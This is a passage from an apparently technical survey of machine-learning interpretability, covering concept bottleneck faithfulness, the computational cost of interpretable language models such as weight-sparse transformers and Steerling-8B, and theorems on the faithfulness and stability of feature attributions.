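A post-hoc concept bottleneck avoids training a new image network. The designer freezes an existing network, learns a projection from its internal activations to named concepts, and trains a small classifier on the concept scores. The concept labels often come from a separate image collection or from a model that links images with text, so nobody has to label the task's own images with concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether each score measures the concept it is named after.

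They first replaced the concepts with random projections, which have no meaning. They used a frozen CLIP ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. As they added more random projections, accuracy approached that of the same network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size.

Simple algebra explains why. Suppose the network's activations are two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and two meaningless "concepts" are

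$$c_1 = a_1 + 2a_2, \qquad c_2 = 3a_1 - a_2.$$

Then $a_1 = (c_1 + 2c_2)/7$ and $a_2 = (3c_1 - c_2)/7$. If the original class score was $5a_1 - a_2$, the new final layer can reproduce it exactly as $(2c_1 + 11c_2)/7$. Someone could call $c_1$ "yellow belly" and $c_2$ "black crown", and the explanation would look normal.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the activations lie in an $m$-dimensional linear subspace, $m$ random projections are almost always enough to recover them exactly. A network may have thousands of activations but a much smaller $m$, so even a fairly narrow bottleneck may preserve all the information in them. Real activations may instead lie on a curved surface, where the argument is less exact and the final classifier may need to be more flexible. Even so, the CIFAR-100 result suggests that the problem is real.

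Schmalwasser and colleagues next experimented with synthetic pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. The correct rule for assigning objects to the 36 classes from these concepts is also known, so they could replace the learned final layer with it. If each score measures the concept it is named after, accuracy should stay high.

| How the concepts were learned | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, learned final layer | Task accuracy, true rule |
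|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, correct labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Visually different images, correct labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Task accuracy with the learned final layer was almost perfect in every row, including the one with labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects described in text. With those labels, the true rule did barely better than guessing, which would succeed once in 36 tries, so task accuracy did not reveal this failure. The concept accuracy of 0.85 is also misleading, because most concepts are absent from any one object and a detector can score well by rarely reporting any. Grounding DINO did struggle to detect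 them.

Random labelling errors did little harm because they average out during training. Let $\tilde c(x)$ be the label that the system receives, $c^*(x)$ the correct label and $f(x)$ the network's activations. For the models that Schmalwasser and colleagues analyse, wrong labels leave the learned projection correct if

$$\mathbb E\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x)) \otimes f(x)\big] = 0,$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every label error by every activation. Random mistakes meet this condition because they have no connection with the image. A labeller that reports "boat" whenever it sees water does not, and the projection learns to detect water.

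They suggest ranking labelling systems by the correlation between label errors and activations, but their own results show that this correlation alone can mislead. Grounding DINO ranked first, with the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), yet the model trained on its labels did worst under the true rule. The size of the errors also matters, and that model used a different bottleneck method from the other two.

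Their check for concepts learned from a separate image collection looks more useful. It trains a simple classifier to tell the network's activations on that collection from its activations on the task images, and it requires no concept labels for the task images. The easier the two sets of activations are to distinguish, the less the user should trust the concepts. In the synthetic experiments, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy.

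These results don't show that every concept bottleneck fails. The post-hoc bottleneck in the first row of the table worked under the true rule when the concept labels were correct and came from the task's own images. The synthetic pictures, simple shapes on a white background, were also unlike the natural photographs Grounding DINO was trained on. Even when the score under the true rule is low, the concept scores may contain useful information, because the learned final layer may be compensating for a consistent error. But a user who reads "red: 0.1" as "not red" would still be misled.

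### Deciding for a particular task

A fair comparison uses the strongest available black box. For tabular data, this usually means testing both boosted trees and a neural network. For images, the interpretable model and the black box should use the same base network and training data, because a better base network can hide a loss of accuracy caused by the interpretability restriction. All the models should be tuned comparably and then tested on cases that weren't used for tuning.

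How much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on how strictly it is restricted, so testing only one isn't enough. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with simple models and gradually increasing complexity, with additive models as an intermediate step. Schneider and Thomas automate a similar search in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*. They tune a model for predictive performance and for three measures of simplicity: few features, few interactions, and few effects that change direction as a feature increases. This produces a range of models, so users can see how much accuracy they gain from each added complication.

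The test set must be large enough to detect a difference that matters. Suppose two models disagree on 100 of 2,000 test cases, and the black box is right on 60 of those and the interpretable model on 40. The black box is one percentage point more accurate, with a standard error of about half a point, so the true difference could be close to zero or two points. A hospital that would accept a loss of two points could choose the interpretable model, while one that would accept only half a point needs more test cases.

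If the interpretable model does worse, the user can look for the cause. For an additive model, the user can train boosted trees to predict its errors and test them on new cases. If the trees predict the errors well, the additive model is missing a pattern, which may be an interaction among three or more features. For a concept bottleneck with yes-or-no values, the user can group the cases by their concept values and find the percentage that don't belong to the most common class in their group. If this is 8 per cent, no final layer can exceed 92 per cent accuracy on those cases, and the model needs more concepts. This check is uninformative if there are so many concepts that every case has its own combination.

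A concept bottleneck that does as well as the black box needs two further tests. One is to replace the named concepts with the same number of random projections and see whether accuracy falls. The other is to round the soft scores to yes or no and retrain the final layer. If accuracy falls sharply after rounding, the model was relying on information in the fractions, and its advantage over a strict bottleneck didn't come from the concepts as a person would read them.

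If one readable model matches the best black box on enough new cases, the task doesn't require sacrificing accuracy for readability. Failing to find such a model is weaker evidence that it does, because the designers may have chosen the wrong format or stopped too early. The exception is when they can prove that the format can't represent what the task needs, as with parity or the two species that share all their concepts.

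## Does the cost of built-in interpretability grow with model size?

The comparisons so far between interpretable models and black boxes have mostly involved models of modest size, but developers keep making language models larger. A restriction that barely affects a small model might severely limit a large one, or its effect might fade as the model grows. OpenAI's most interpretable language models need at least a hundred times as much computation as ordinary ones, while Guide Labs reports a small, fixed penalty for its model Steerling-8B.

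### What would count as a fixed cost

Developers usually measure a language model's capability by its loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss falls as they spend more computation $C$ on training, roughly following

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\beta},$$

where $L_\infty$ is a limit that no amount of computation gets below.

Suppose making a model readable always raises its loss by the same amount $\delta$. This cost is fixed in loss, but it grows in computation. If $r$ stands for $A\,C^{-\beta}$, the part of the loss that more training can still remove, the readable model uses

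$$\left(\frac{r+\delta}{r}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

times as much computation as an ordinary model with the same loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $r = 1$, that is 1.6 times as much. A thousandfold increase in $C$ halves $r$, which raises the ratio to 2.6, and another thousandfold increase raises it to 6.2. A claim that the cost is fixed therefore has to say what it is counting.

### Transformers with most weights at zero

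In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each neuron has thousands of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and removed nearly all of these connections during training by setting their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After every training step, their program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix. It starts with a dense network and gradually keeps fewer weights, usually over the first half of training.

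Interpretability is measured on 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that can still reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. The program freezes every neuron and channel outside the circuit at its average value over the training data. A network counts as more interpretable if its circuits have fewer connections, averaged over the tasks.

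The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. When Gao and colleagues disabled only the circuit for a task, the rest of the network did badly at that task.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

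Gao and colleagues used a circuit for nested lists to predict a model's mistakes. The circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01. The researchers therefore expected the model to close too few brackets in long nested lists, and it did, even without pruning. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had seen is stronger evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

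But they examined only three tasks this closely, and chose them because the circuits looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. In the nested-list circuit, the six channels they described have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out add another 1,217. They think it would be hard to trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

Circuit size is also an incomplete measure of readability, because a tiny circuit could consist of neurons that nobody can make sense of. Gao and colleagues therefore tested whether circuits still work when each neuron or channel is allowed only two values. If a circuit does, a reader needs to know only whether each part is on or off. For a given total size, models with more non-zero weights generally did better on this test, the opposite of the result for circuit size, although the data were noisy.

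A study from July 2026 looked at single weights instead of circuits. For each weight, a language model wrote a short description of the texts on which removing that weight changes the predictions, and the researchers checked the description on new text. They tested two sparse and two dense transformers. More weights had a reliable description in the sparse ones, but still only 12 to 31 per cent. The test is demanding, because a weight may do something sensible that one short description can't cover. Still, the result suggests that most of a sparse network is unexplained.

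### The price of sparse weights

When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller but the loss rose, which is the expected trade-off between readability and capability. When they instead kept the number of non-zero weights fixed and made the network wider, the circuits became smaller and the loss fell. A wider network spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron needs fewer.

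This comparison leaves out computation, so it does not show that size solves the problem. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, a network with a million non-zero weights has a billion weights in total, and the training program computes a gradient for all of them to decide which to keep. Graphics processors also gain little from scattered zeros because their fastest units multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

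Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of the same capability, both to train and to run. They expect better software to help, but think scattered weights can never be as efficient as dense ones. They also struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. More training data didn't help, since it lowered the loss but usually made the circuits larger.

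The study establishes that the ratio is high, but the range of 100 to 1,000 is an overall estimate and doesn't show whether the ratio rises with capability.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways around the inefficiency, which are to improve training methods or to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began work on the second by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals at each layer. They took a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to "single", and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change in another task had a weaker effect, and both models had only four layers.

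### How Steerling-8B divides up a score

Steerling-8B restricts much less of the network. It has about eight billion parameters and writes text by filling in masked positions, in blocks of 64 tokens. Its transformer layers, the backbone, are dense and free to compute however they like. The restriction comes just before the output, where a concept module divides the backbone's final vector $h$ into three parts:

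$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

The part $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, such as a topic or a tone of voice. The part $\hat u$ is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that the model learned without names, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The score $s$ of a possible output token is linear in $h$, so it divides in the same way:

$$s = s_{\text{named}} + s_{\text{unnamed}} + s_{\text{rest}},$$

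where each term is the product of one part of $h$ and the token's vector of output weights. A score of 5 might consist of 2 from named concepts, 2.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. A user can then divide the first 2 further, concept by concept. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token.

Madsen and colleagues use the usual training on concept labels, but they also train the unnamed part of the model to reproduce what the labelled concepts don't capture, and penalise correlation between that part and the labelled concepts. They drop the unnamed part at random during training so that the model can't depend on it completely.

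### The scaling experiment

To measure how the module affects loss, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. Two used ordinary left-to-right prediction and two used Steerling's masked prediction, with the module included in one family of each pair. For each family, they trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets, giving smaller models more text to keep total computation about the same within a budget. They then fitted curves to the losses. The table shows how the lowest loss at each budget changes with computation ($L \propto C^{\alpha}$) and, from a separate fit, the limit $L_\infty$ with its 90 per cent interval.

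| Family | Exponent $\alpha$ | Fitted limit | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Masked | −0.053 | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Masked with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount for each kind of backbone and that the performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. But a different exponent means the gap in loss changes with scale. Taken literally, the exponents imply that a thousandfold increase in computation would cut the masked models' loss to 69 per cent of its starting value without the module and to 61 per cent with it. The fitted limits are also lower with the module. On this reading, the restriction would eventually make models better, which is hard to believe.

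The more likely explanation, which Madsen and colleagues also give, is that the concept list distorts the small models. The list is the same length for every model, so the module's share of the total parameters falls from 89 per cent in the smallest model, with a backbone of about 10 million parameters, to 4 per cent at eight billion. Most of the smallest model is therefore a concept list that it can barely use. This puts small models with the module at a disadvantage, and part of their rapid improvement comes from that disadvantage shrinking as the models grow. The experiment can't separate this effect from a cost that stays fixed or slowly grows.

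The budgets also make the comparison harder. Because the module overwhelmed the smallest models, the families with concepts got larger budgets, from $10^{19}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ for those without. Only two of the four budgets are the same. These ranges span factors of only 31 and 17, not the three orders of magnitude that Madsen and colleagues describe. The intervals for the limits are wide because such narrow ranges provide little information about much larger models.

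The module's share of parameters falls with model size only if the list of named concepts stays short. Each named concept needs two vectors as long as $h$, one to detect the concept and one to add it to the output. In Steerling-8B these vectors have 4,096 entries, so the named concepts take about 276 million parameters. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. With the same design, one million named concepts would take 8.2 billion parameters, more than the entire current model. If larger models need longer lists because they learn more concepts, the share may not fall much.

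### What the eight-billion-parameter model adds

Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the experiment. The curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. A simple power law without a lower limit predicted 2.25. The fitted curve's prediction is quite good for such a long extrapolation, especially since Steerling-8B used a different mixture of training text and a different masking schedule. This shows that one can predict the loss of a model with the module, but not how much the module raises the loss. Measuring that increase requires an eight-billion-parameter model trained in the same way without the module, and the experiment's models without it stop at much smaller budgets.

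The comparison with other developers' models can't fill this gap. On seven benchmarks, the base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. Steerling-8B was about 10 per cent below their mean of 57.8, although they were trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. This is a respectable result, and it shows that a concept module doesn't have to ruin a model of this size. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B was further behind, averaging 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks compared with a mean of 45.4 for five other models.

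Neither gap measures how much interpretability lowers scores. The other models had more computation, which would help them with or without a module, and most of their scores come from their own developers' reports, so the test conditions may differ. Steerling-8B also had problems unrelated to concepts. Its training text contained little mathematics or code, and a schedule that masked too much text damaged its general knowledge until the developers corrected it later in training. These problems may have made the module seem to lower scores more than it does.

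In a smaller experiment, at one billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder $\varepsilon$, so that every prediction had to pass through the named and unnamed concepts. Capability fell enough that they kept the remainder. The module's small loss of capability therefore depends partly on letting the model bypass the concepts.

### Does the model become easier to understand?

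Madsen and colleagues report that four measures of interpretability improve with computation. One is the share of each score that comes from the concept module, calculated as

$$\frac{|s_{\text{named}}| + |s_{\text{unnamed}}|}{|s_{\text{named}}| + |s_{\text{unnamed}}| + |s_{\text{rest}}|}.$$

The share was 0.876 for Steerling-8B before instruction training. This figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't show that people can understand nearly 88 per cent of a prediction. Since training pushes the unnamed part to absorb whatever the named concepts miss, the share could approach 1 even if the named concepts contributed nothing. The absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the two concept parts are 10 and −9 and the remainder is 1, the formula gives 0.95, but the remainder supplies half of the total score of 2.

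The loss of 0.002 for detecting named concepts is also less impressive than it looks. Almost every concept is absent from almost every passage, so the average loss over all of them is bound to be small. If a passage contained ten of the 33,732 concepts, a detector that gave every concept the same probability, 10 in 33,732, regardless of the passage, would have a loss of about 0.0027.

Another measure is how well the tokens that a concept's vector promotes match the concept's name. Mistral-Small, a language model, gave Steerling-8B 3.77 out of 5 on this measure. The same model had written the tags from which the developers built the concept list. The developers also had people compare the automatic names with names that other people had written for the same lists of typical words. On average, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 and the human ones 3.50. This supports the quality of the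 names, but it doesn't test how the model uses the concepts.

The last measure, for which lower is better, checks whether named and unnamed concepts carry different information. It showed the clearest sign of a problem at scale. It rose sharply in the final third of Steerling-8B's main training run, which hadn't been visible in small trials. Further training brought it down to 1.55, but instruction training raised it to 2.86. The predictions from small models also disagree. The 1.55 is better than the 2.16 predicted by a curve based on computation alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a curve that took account of both model size and training text and fitted the small models better.

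### Are these the concepts the model computes with?

In a short forum post about the model's earlier release, *Steerling-8B*, a commenter objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The commenter asks specialists to correct any misunderstanding, but the objection deserves an answer.

The concepts do affect the score in the sense that removing one and leaving everything else alone lowers the score by exactly what that concept added, as in any concept bottleneck with a linear final layer. But here this exactness comes from arithmetic, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The three parts therefore add up to $h$ for any choice of concepts, even random vectors, and together they produce the same output as passing $h$ straight to the output layer. If the user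 recalculated the remainder after removing a concept, it would absorb the whole change and the score would stay the same.

The module also runs only after the backbone has finished, so a large contribution from the concept "legal writing" doesn't show whether that concept influenced any earlier step. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and claim to explain only particular contributions to the output, not every neuron.

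Their steering tests provide some evidence about the backbone. They added a concept's vector to the signals in its later layers and checked whether the text moved towards that concept. After the main training run, this raised the average concept score from 0.03 to 1.07 out of 2, so the vectors can influence what the model writes. But about a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers added the vectors. They attribute this to the absence of such additions in training. The module's use of different vectors to detect a concept and to write it into the output may also contribute, since adding the output vector doesn't necessarily trigger detection.

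They then trained the model to respond to added concepts, and the score rose to 1.25. This training makes the concepts more useful for controlling the output. The higher score is weaker evidence for the explanations, because a model trained to respond to an added vector may still not rely on that vector when nobody adds it.

### Why the two studies differ, and how to settle the question

Gao and colleagues restrict every layer so that a person can follow the computation from input to output, which carries an enormous penalty. The penalty is small for Madsen and colleagues, who restrict only the last step and allow unnamed concepts and a remainder. The two results don't conflict, because the models provide very different amounts of explanation.

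Neither study shows what would happen in the largest models now in use. Gao and colleagues worked with small models trained on Python code, and OpenAI says there is no guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), the lead author's announcement, sets a more modest goal of a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, from 2020. Madsen and colleagues think a state-of-the-art interpretable model is feasible, but they are extrapolating from models with eight billion parameters or fewer.

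A better experiment would train pairs of models, one with the restriction and one without, on the same text and with the same compute budgets, ranging from about $10^{20}$ to at least $10^{23}$ operations. The smallest models should be large enough that the concept list doesn't make up most of them. Researchers would then calculate how much computation an ordinary model needs to match the loss of each readable model. If the readable models need 1.2 times as much at every budget, the proportional overhead is fixed, but if the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.5 to 2 as budgets increase, the overhead grows with scale.

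The amount of explanation has to stay the same across model sizes, or a larger model could keep its loss low by relying more on its unexplained parts. For a concept model, this could mean requiring named concepts alone to account for a set share of the output, and repeating the experiment with a list of concepts that grows with the model. For sparse transformers, it could mean comparing only models whose circuits for the same tasks are equally small. People outside the company should then choose new inputs, use the explanations to predict the effect of disabling a concept or connection, and run the model to check their predictions.

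## Can one explanation be stable, cheap and faithful?

Someone who has to explain an existing black box can choose the explanation method but can't make the model more readable. A proof that stability, efficiency and faithfulness conflict would rule out a method with all three, but a drawback that researchers have only observed in existing methods might disappear with more computation, a smoother model or a different test.

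### The most faithful attribution

Because infidelity is the average squared error of a prediction that is linear in the attributions, finding the attribution that minimises it is an ordinary least-squares problem. The solution that Yeh and colleagues give is equivalent to

$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big],$$

provided the random changes $I$ vary enough for the inverse to exist. The second factor averages each feature's change multiplied by the fall in output, and the first corrects for features that change together.

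An example is the two-detector alarm $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, where we are equally likely to remove detector 1, detector 2 or both. Only the joint removal lowers the output, so the second factor is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. The matrix $\mathbb{E}[II^\top]$ has $\tfrac23$ on its diagonal and $\tfrac13$ elsewhere, which gives $\phi^* = (\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. This attribution had lower infidelity than occlusion and the Shapley values in the earlier comparison, and no other pair of numbers can have lower infidelity.

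Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar attributions are each optimal for a particular kind of change. For every row except the first, multiplying $\phi^*$ by the difference between input and baseline gives a contribution.

| Change to the input | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | The gradient |
| Resetting one feature at a time to zero | Occlusion |
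| Resetting random groups of features, with KernelSHAP's weights | Shapley values |
| The whole difference between input and baseline | Any attribution that satisfies completeness, such as Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT |

### Gradients without derivatives

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, gives the same attribution on average as C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME draws inputs from a bell-shaped distribution around $x$, runs the model on them, and fits a linear function to the outputs, without computing any gradients.

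With one feature, the reason is short. Let $\varepsilon$ be the noise, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $p$ its density. The least-squares slope is the average of $\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)$ divided by $\sigma^2$. For this distribution $p'(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\, p(\varepsilon)/\sigma^2$, so integration by parts gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int \varepsilon\, f(x+\varepsilon)\, p(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = -\int f(x+\varepsilon)\, p'(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \int f'(x+\varepsilon)\, p(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon .$$

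The right-hand side is SmoothGrad. With several features and independent noise, the same step works for each feature separately. For the ripple function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ at $x = 0$, SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.003$ gave 1.11. A user who can only run the model would get the same 1.11 from C-LIME.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree exactly only with infinitely many samples. With 50 samples of the ripple function, the standard error is about 1 for SmoothGrad and 0.33 for C-LIME, so the perturbation method is more stable. With many features, the gradient method can have the advantage. If the model is linear, a single gradient gives every attribution exactly, while C-LIME's regression needs at least one more model run than there are features. Access to gradients can therefore save a lot of computation without changing what the explanation describes.

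### No explanation is best everywhere

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats an explanation as a simple model $g$ that approximates $f$ around an input $x_0$. The simple model comes from a class $\mathcal G$, such as all linear functions. Explanation methods then differ in the neighbourhood where $g$ should approximate $f$ and in how they measure the error.

The paper proves a "no free lunch" theorem about this choice. Let $d(f, \mathcal G)$ be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any member of $\mathcal G$ can achieve. However well an explanation matches the model in one neighbourhood of $x_0$, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal G)$. This is because the explanation is a member of $\mathcal G$, so its error must reach $d(f, \mathcal G)$ at some input. The line segment from $x_0$ to that input is then such a neighbourhood.

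Suppose the alarm's two detectors always give the same reading $t$, between 0 and 1, so the output is $\min(1, 2t)$. The table shows the error of three linear explanations.

| Explanation | Error at $t=0$ | Error at $t=0.5$ | Error at $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2t$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $t + 0.25$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first line is exact for low readings and the second for high ones. The third has the smallest worst-case error of any line, so $d(f, \mathcal G) = 0.25$, but it isn't exact at any of these three readings.

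The theorem rules out a method that users could recommend for every purpose without asking which inputs they want to compare. It excludes nothing when the model is linear, because $d(f,\mathcal G)$ is then zero. The bad neighbourhood may also lie among inputs nobody cares about.

How much an explanation at one input reveals about the model at others depends on what the user already knows about the model, as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves. If the user knows only that the model is a polynomial, its gradient at $x_0$ reveals nothing useful about its labels elsewhere. For any finite list of other inputs and any labels for them, some polynomial gives those labels and also matches the model's value and gradient at $x_0$.

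The gradient does become informative if the model's gradients are bounded and can't change too fast. Suppose a model of one feature has a slope of 2 at $x_0$ and a curvature of at most 1. Increasing the feature by $\lambda$ then raises the output by at least $2\lambda - \lambda^2/2$, so an increase of 1 raises it by at least 1.5. For increases above 4, this bound is negative and no longer guarantees that the output rises.

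### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Many users want to learn something simple from an attribution, such as whether raising a feature slightly will raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that some popular methods can fail even at this. Their result covers every method that satisfies both completeness and the linearity axiom of the Shapley value, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. For moderately rich model classes, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

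Two models with one feature show why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and let

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \min(3x,\; 2 - x).$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. But raising $x$ to 1.1 raises the output of $f_A$ to 1.1 and lowers the output of $f_B$ to 0.9.

Now suppose a user has some rule for predicting from the attribution whether the output will rise. The rule may involve tossing a coin. If it predicts a rise with probability $q$ when the attribution is 1, it is right about $f_A$ with probability $q$ and about $f_B$ with probability $1-q$. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models whose output rises, and specificity its lowest chance over all models whose output doesn't. Then

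$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

and a coin toss that ignores the attribution already reaches 1. Attributions for other features don't help. The two functions could each be one term in a longer sum whose other terms are identical, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP would then give both models the same full list of attributions.

This argument requires the class to contain models that differ near the input and make up the difference elsewhere. A single bend in the model is enough for this. Some of the baseline must also lie outside the region that the question is about. For SHAP, which can average over many reference inputs, this means some of those inputs.

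Several questions can still be answered. If the user asks what happens when every feature returns to the baseline, completeness gives the exact answer. If the model is linear, dividing each contribution by the change in its feature gives the slope everywhere. The plain gradient isn't complete, but it distinguishes the two models, with a slope of 1 for $f_A$ and $-1$ for $f_B$, so it answers the question for a small enough change. One extra run of the model, at 1.1, answers it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that once a user has defined the task, running the model repeatedly can beat more elaborate attribution methods.

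The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are useless for the networks people train. If trained networks rarely bend the way $f_B$ does, a positive attribution could still be decent evidence that raising a feature raises the output. But someone would have to show that the kind of network in question rarely bends that way.

### Stability that improves faithfulness

An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable, but for most models it is unfaithful. Yeh and colleagues show that stability and faithfulness can improve together when the explanation is allowed to vary. They average an explanation over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. The max-sensitivity of the result is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation over those inputs, because the length of an average of differences can't exceed the average of their lengths.

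Their second theorem concerns infidelity. If $\phi_k$ is the smoothed explanation and $k(x,z)$ is the weight that it gives to the nearby input $z$, then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_k, f, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, z)\, k(x,z)\, dz .$$

The number $C_1$ is small when the model's response varies little across nearby inputs relative to the size of the explanation's errors. $C_2$ is at most 1 and is small when the errors at neighbouring inputs cancel. With $C_1 = 0.01$ and $C_2 = 0.5$, the factor is 0.625, so smoothing brings infidelity at least 37.5 per cent below the neighbourhood average. With $C_1 = 0.04$, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if $C_2$ is below 0.6. Yeh and colleagues state the condition $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt 2$, but the bound makes sense only for $C_1$ below $\tfrac14$, since the denominator is otherwise zero or negative.

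The ripple function shows how errors can cancel. Its slope is 11 at one point and $-9$ at a neighbouring one. For an increase of 0.1 in $x$, these slopes imply changes in output of 1.1 and $-0.9$, but the output rises by about 0.1 from either point. The errors are therefore about 1 and $-1$, and their average is about zero. The example also illustrates another of their results, that if an explanation varies much more between neighbouring inputs than the model's response does, its infidelity must be large for at least one of those inputs, so this kind of instability is a sign of unfaithfulness.

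Too much smoothing reverses the gain in faithfulness. When Yeh and colleagues widened the averaging radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on handwritten digits, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

They also compared methods from both families on the same images. The table gives averages over 50 images per dataset, and lower is better throughout. They measured infidelity by removing random squares, and the last row is the attribution they fitted to minimise infidelity for exactly those removals.

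| Explanation | Sensitivity, digits | Infidelity, digits | Sensitivity, ImageNet | Infidelity, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 0.26 | 1.72 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation, smoothed | 0.29 | 1.88 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
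| KernelSHAP | 0.35 | 1.20 | – | – |
| Fitted to square removals | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Smoothing never made either measure worse, although it didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, the gradient's sensitivity was 1.15 with and without it.

The fitted attribution has the lowest infidelity by design. It is also the most stable on digits, but the least stable on ImageNet. Too few samples may explain the ImageNet result, which would otherwise suggest a trade-off between low infidelity and stability. Yeh and colleagues sampled 20,000 changes for each fitted attribution, compared with 200 noisy copies for each smoothed one. A digit has 784 pixels, so there were about 25 samples for each unknown value. For ImageNet they grouped pixels into two-by-two blocks. If the images had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, that left 12,544 unknowns with about 1.6 samples each. KernelSHAP did even worse on ImageNet,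 where it produced only noise.

Smoothed guided backpropagation is the most stable method on ImageNet and has lower infidelity than any of the gradient or Integrated Gradients variants. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps barely change when every weight in the network is randomized. Stability and low infidelity together therefore don't establish that an explanation depends on what the network has learned.

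### Conflicts that no method can avoid

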